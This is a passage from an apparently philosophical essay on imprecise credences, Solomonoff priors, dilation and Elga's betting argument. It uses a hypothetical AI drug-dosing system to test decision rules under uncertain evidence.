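Ranges and permissivism are independent. Seamus Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) combines ranges with uniqueness, while Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) rejects ranges and leaves permissivism open.

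When it is vague what counts as evidence, the result may be separate probabilities rather than a continuous range. Suppose the system has processed a case report but would retrieve it only if asked exactly the right question. The probability of an interaction is 3.9% if the report counts as evidence, which makes Y the better choice, and 2% if it doesn't, which makes X better. Nothing supports a figure in between, such as 3%.

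### Two attempts to fix the starting probabilities

Timothy Williamson, who identifies evidence with knowledge, derives evidential probabilities from a single initial distribution, *P*. If *E* is everything an agent knows, the evidential probability of a claim *C* is *P*(*C* given *E*). *P* measures something like how plausible a claim is in itself, before any investigation, and is not anyone's credence. Williamson does not specify its values. He compares probability to possibility, which is also hard to define precisely but is indispensable and obeys some exact rules.

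The comparison is a fair defence of using the notion, but it doesn't help the dosing system, which can't determine whether *P* agrees with Laplace's rule or the Jeffreys prior.

Ray Solomonoff's prior, from the 1960s, is much more specific. It treats observations as a string of 0s and 1s and considers every program that could produce them on a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. A program *n* bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves the weight. To predict the next bit, one takes the programs that fit the data so far and compares the total weight of those that output 0 next with the total weight of those that output 1.

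The length of a program depends on the machine. Suppose that, among the programs that fit the system's data, the shortest one that implies X is dangerous is six bits longer than the shortest one that implies X is safe, and that the other programs have little weight. The odds of danger are then 1 to 64, or about 1.5%, which makes X worth 8.3. If the difference on another machine is only three bits, the odds are 1 to 8, or about 11%, and X is worth −2.2.

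Such differences are limited, because one universal machine can imitate another by running a translation program. If translating in either direction takes at most *c* bits, the probabilities that the two machines give to any data differ by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. This limit stays the same as data accumulate, so enough data will overcome the difference. But if *c* is 100, the factor can be as large as 10³⁰. Suppose one machine's probabilities favour a 5% rate of harm over a 2% rate by that much. Cancelling the advantage would take about 2,200 unharmed patients in a row, and the system has 20.

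Choosing the simplest machine doesn't help, because judging which machine is simplest raises the same problem. Besides, no program can calculate Solomonoff's weights exactly, so a bounded agent could only approximate them.

### Sets of probabilities

Many philosophers and statisticians represent an agent's opinion by a set of probability functions instead of looking for a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. For the 20 patients, one member uses Laplace's rule, another uses the Jeffreys prior, and the rest add numbers of imaginary patients between those two. Each member responds to new evidence separately. After ten more unharmed patients, the members' probabilities of harm range from 1.6% to 3.1%, and every member favours X.

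James Joyce defends using sets of probabilities by distinguishing the balance of evidence from its weight. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and a second coin, which may be biased, has never been tossed. The evidence about both coins is evenly balanced, but there is much more of it about the first coin. Assigning each a single probability of 50% would hide this difference. Joyce thinks the proper response to incomplete evidence is to have no precise probability, rather than to divide probability evenly.

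Elga gives an example that makes imprecise credences attractive, although he ends up rejecting them. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems wrong to be exactly 54% confident that the next object will be toothpaste, and more computing power would not help. Schoenfield argued in 2012 that evidence always supports a precise credence, and that limited computing capacity is an agent's only excuse for not having one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her argument shows only that some imprecision comes from complexity, not that all of it does.

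Those who prefer single probabilities can represent the weight of evidence by how much new evidence would change a probability. With the Jeffreys prior, one harmed patient after the 20 unharmed ones would raise the probability of harm from 2.4% to 6.8%. If the system had data on 10,000 patients, 240 of them harmed, one more harmed patient would barely change the probability from 2.4%.

But this doesn't justify treating the two coins differently in a bet, although many people do. In a problem due to Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of the three colours. Preferring red to blue requires *r* > *b*, while the other preference requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and so *b*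 > *r*. No single probability function allows both preferences. A set of probability functions does, if people prefer bets with known odds. But they may instead suspect that anyone who offers them a bet knows more than they do.

A set also has to leave some priors out. If the committee includes members with every possible opinion about the rate of harm, its estimates still range from 0 to 100% after any number of patients, because some members started almost certain that X was deadly. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Susanna Rinard concludes that total ignorance is never a legitimate starting point, and Bradley argues that many imprecise credences avoid the problem. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem is more general than people had thought.

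Excluding the extreme priors requires a boundary, and a sharp boundary may be as arbitrary as a sharp probability. If the lowest acceptable probability for the 20 patients were 3.7% instead of 2.4%, every member of the set would favour Y. Using a set of sets would raise the same problem, since it would need a boundary too. Jon Williamson (not Timothy) therefore recommends stopping at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes the practical view that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires.

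Joyce also holds that accuracy is what makes credences rational. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) argue in *Scoring Imprecise Credences* that he can't hold this and also defend imprecise credences. An agent with a sharp credence expects that credence to get the best Brier score, but no numerical score works this way for sets of credences.

### White's coin

Roger White's objection uses a fair coin and a claim *Q* that you know nothing about. Someone who knows whether *Q* is true labels the heads side with whichever is true, "*Q*" or "not *Q*", and the tails side with the other. You can't see which side is heads. The coin lands with "*Q*" on top.

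Before you saw the result, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now the coin shows heads if *Q* is true and tails if it is false. If *q* is the probability of *Q*, the probability of heads given what you see is

(½ × *q*) / (½ × *q* + ½ × (1 − *q*)) = *q*.

Since your credence in *Q* ranges from 0 to 1, your credence in heads does too. The same would have happened if "not *Q*" had landed on top. This widening is called dilation. White finds it absurd that seeing a claim you know nothing about should make you lose a precise opinion about a fair coin. He adds that if you know you will end up with a certain credence whatever you learn, you should already have it. This is a version of the Reflection principle.

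Defenders of sets reply that the inscription is relevant to each committee member. A member who is 90% confident of *Q* should become 90% confident of heads on seeing "*Q*", and 10% confident on seeing "not *Q*". The range is the same either way, but each member's confidence in heads depends on which inscription you see, so you don't know in advance what your full state of opinion will be. Topey objects in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account together with Reflection can lead to inconsistent beliefs, so Joyce's supporters must either reject Reflection or accept precise credences in this case.

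Dilation can give you a reason to avoid information. Suppose you can have either a ticket that pays 10 if the coin landed heads or a prize worth 4, and you judge options by their lowest expected value over the range. Before you look at the coin, the ticket is worth 5, so you would take it. After you look, its lowest expected value is 0, so you would take the prize. If you foresee this, you should give up as much as 1 to avoid looking.

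Searching for evidence would then not always be worthwhile, even when it is free. Kiesewetter's general constraint counts the evidence an agent would have if it did as it ought, so facts that a cautious agent ought to avoid learning would not bear on its later choice.

### Elga's pair of bets

Elga argues that no acceptable rule connects ranges of probability to choices. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. You learn that you will be offered two bets, one immediately after the other, and that your opinion about rain won't change in between. You care only about the expected amount of money you win.

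| Choice | If it rains | If it doesn't | Expected value over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −10 | 15 | −5 to 12.5 |
| Bet B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a sharp credence never refuses both bets, because bet A is favourable if the probability of rain is below 60% and bet B is favourable if it is above 40%. But each bet is better than nothing on some probabilities in your range and worse on others. Isaac Levi's rule permits any option that is best on some probability in the set, at least when the agent's values impose no further conditions. It therefore allows you to refuse A and then refuse B, although accepting both would have gained you 5 for certain.

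Elga considers several repairs. A person could bet as if her credence were the midpoint of the range, here 45%, but the evidence would then fix exact betting odds, which defenders of ranges wanted to avoid. Refusing A could instead narrow her range to 60–80%, so that she has to accept B. By the same reasoning, though, putting on a raincoat should make her more confident of rain. She could also plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga objects that once she has refused A, accepting B affects her money exactly as it would if nobody had offered her A. If she cares only about money, it is hard to see why her earlier refusal should matter.

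The rule of maximizing the worst expected value escapes the objection if the agent foresees her later choice and reasons backwards from it. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because having both guarantees 5 and A alone might be worth −5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B too and end up with 0. She therefore accepts both. Elga first counted this rule among those that fail, but *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) withdraws the claim. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also defends a rule that forbids refusing both bets. However, maximizing the worst expected value sometimes requires paying to avoid information, as White's coin illustrated.

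Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue instead that Elga's standards are too strict and that a rule may permit refusing both bets. They point out that his argument, if it worked, would also show that any two goods can be compared. Sarah Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), compares the bets to moral dilemmas and treats our conflicting reactions as evidence for imprecise credences.

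Giving up a certain gain of 5 hardly seems rational, but Levi's rule can avoid this if it is applied to whole plans. Taking both bets is better by 5 than taking neither, whatever the probability, so taking neither is never the best plan. Elga asks why an agent should stick to its plan, which is a real difficulty for a person. It is less pressing for the dosing system, because a developer can choose a policy for all patients in advance and build it in.

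Another reply is that a set can be the right model of belief even if no good decision rule goes with it. That may satisfy an epistemologist, but an evidence-relative ought needs a decision rule.

### Choosing between X and Y

With 20 unharmed patients, X is worth between 5.0 and about 7.4, and Y is worth 6.

| Decision rule | Recommendation | Is there one drug the system ought to recommend? |
|---|---|---|
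| Maximize the worst expected value | Y, because 6 is more than 5.0 | Yes |
| Permit any option that is best on some probability in the range | X or Y | No |
| Use the midpoint of the range | X, worth about 6.2 | Yes |

The midpoint rule's answer depends too much on where the range ends. If the top of the range were 5% instead of 4.5%, the midpoint would be about 3.7% and the rule would favour Y.

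Maximizing the worst expected value gives a definite answer, but only by adding more caution than the evidence and the value of −100 already justify. Suppose the probability of harm ranged from 0.1% to 3.7%, so that X was worth between 5.9 and 9.9. An agent following the rule would still choose Y, giving up a possible gain of almost 4 to avoid a possible loss of less than 0.1.

The permissive rule fits the evidence from the 20 patients better, because nothing in that evidence favours one prior over the other. Under this rule, the system ought to recommend X or Y, but may choose either. The drugs are not tied, because a slight improvement to one would break a tie. If Y were worth 6.1 instead of 6, X would still be best on some of the probabilities, so both drugs would remain permissible. The rule excludes a third drug worth 5.5 for certain, since Y is better whatever the probability. When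 all the probabilities in the range favour X, as they do after 30 unharmed patients, the system ought to recommend X.

Smith's example of Harry is harder for the permissive rule. Harry can't estimate the probabilities, but he knows that doing nothing does not maximize expected value. On every probability he hasn't ruled out, either treatment F or treatment G is better than doing nothing, so the rule forbids doing nothing, which is what Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do. If Harry's range of probabilities is wide enough, he maximizes the worst expected value by doing nothing, because F could be worth nearly −110 and G nearly −160, whereas doing nothing is never worse than −30. A rule that seems too cautious for the 20 patients may therefore be better when an agent knows very little and the possible harms are very unequal.

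If the evidence instead supports one sharp probability that nobody can know, the system could give each candidate probability some weight and act on the average. With equal weights for 2.4% and 4.5%, the average is about 3.5%, which favours X. But if Laplace's rule is correct, the evidence-relative ought still requires Y. The system would then be acting sensibly but not doing what it ought, which was the complaint against the Objective View in Jackson's case. If the evidence permits several sharp credences, a system that has adopted one of them ought to act on it, and the only open question is which one to adopt.

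None of these rules settles whether a half-noticed case report belongs to the system's evidence. If there is time, the system can reread the report. It then clearly has the evidence and ought to recommend Y. If there isn't time, there may be no fact about which drug it ought to recommend. A developer can still set a practical cutoff, for example by counting as evidence whatever the system would find if it checked its files for each of the patient's medicines.
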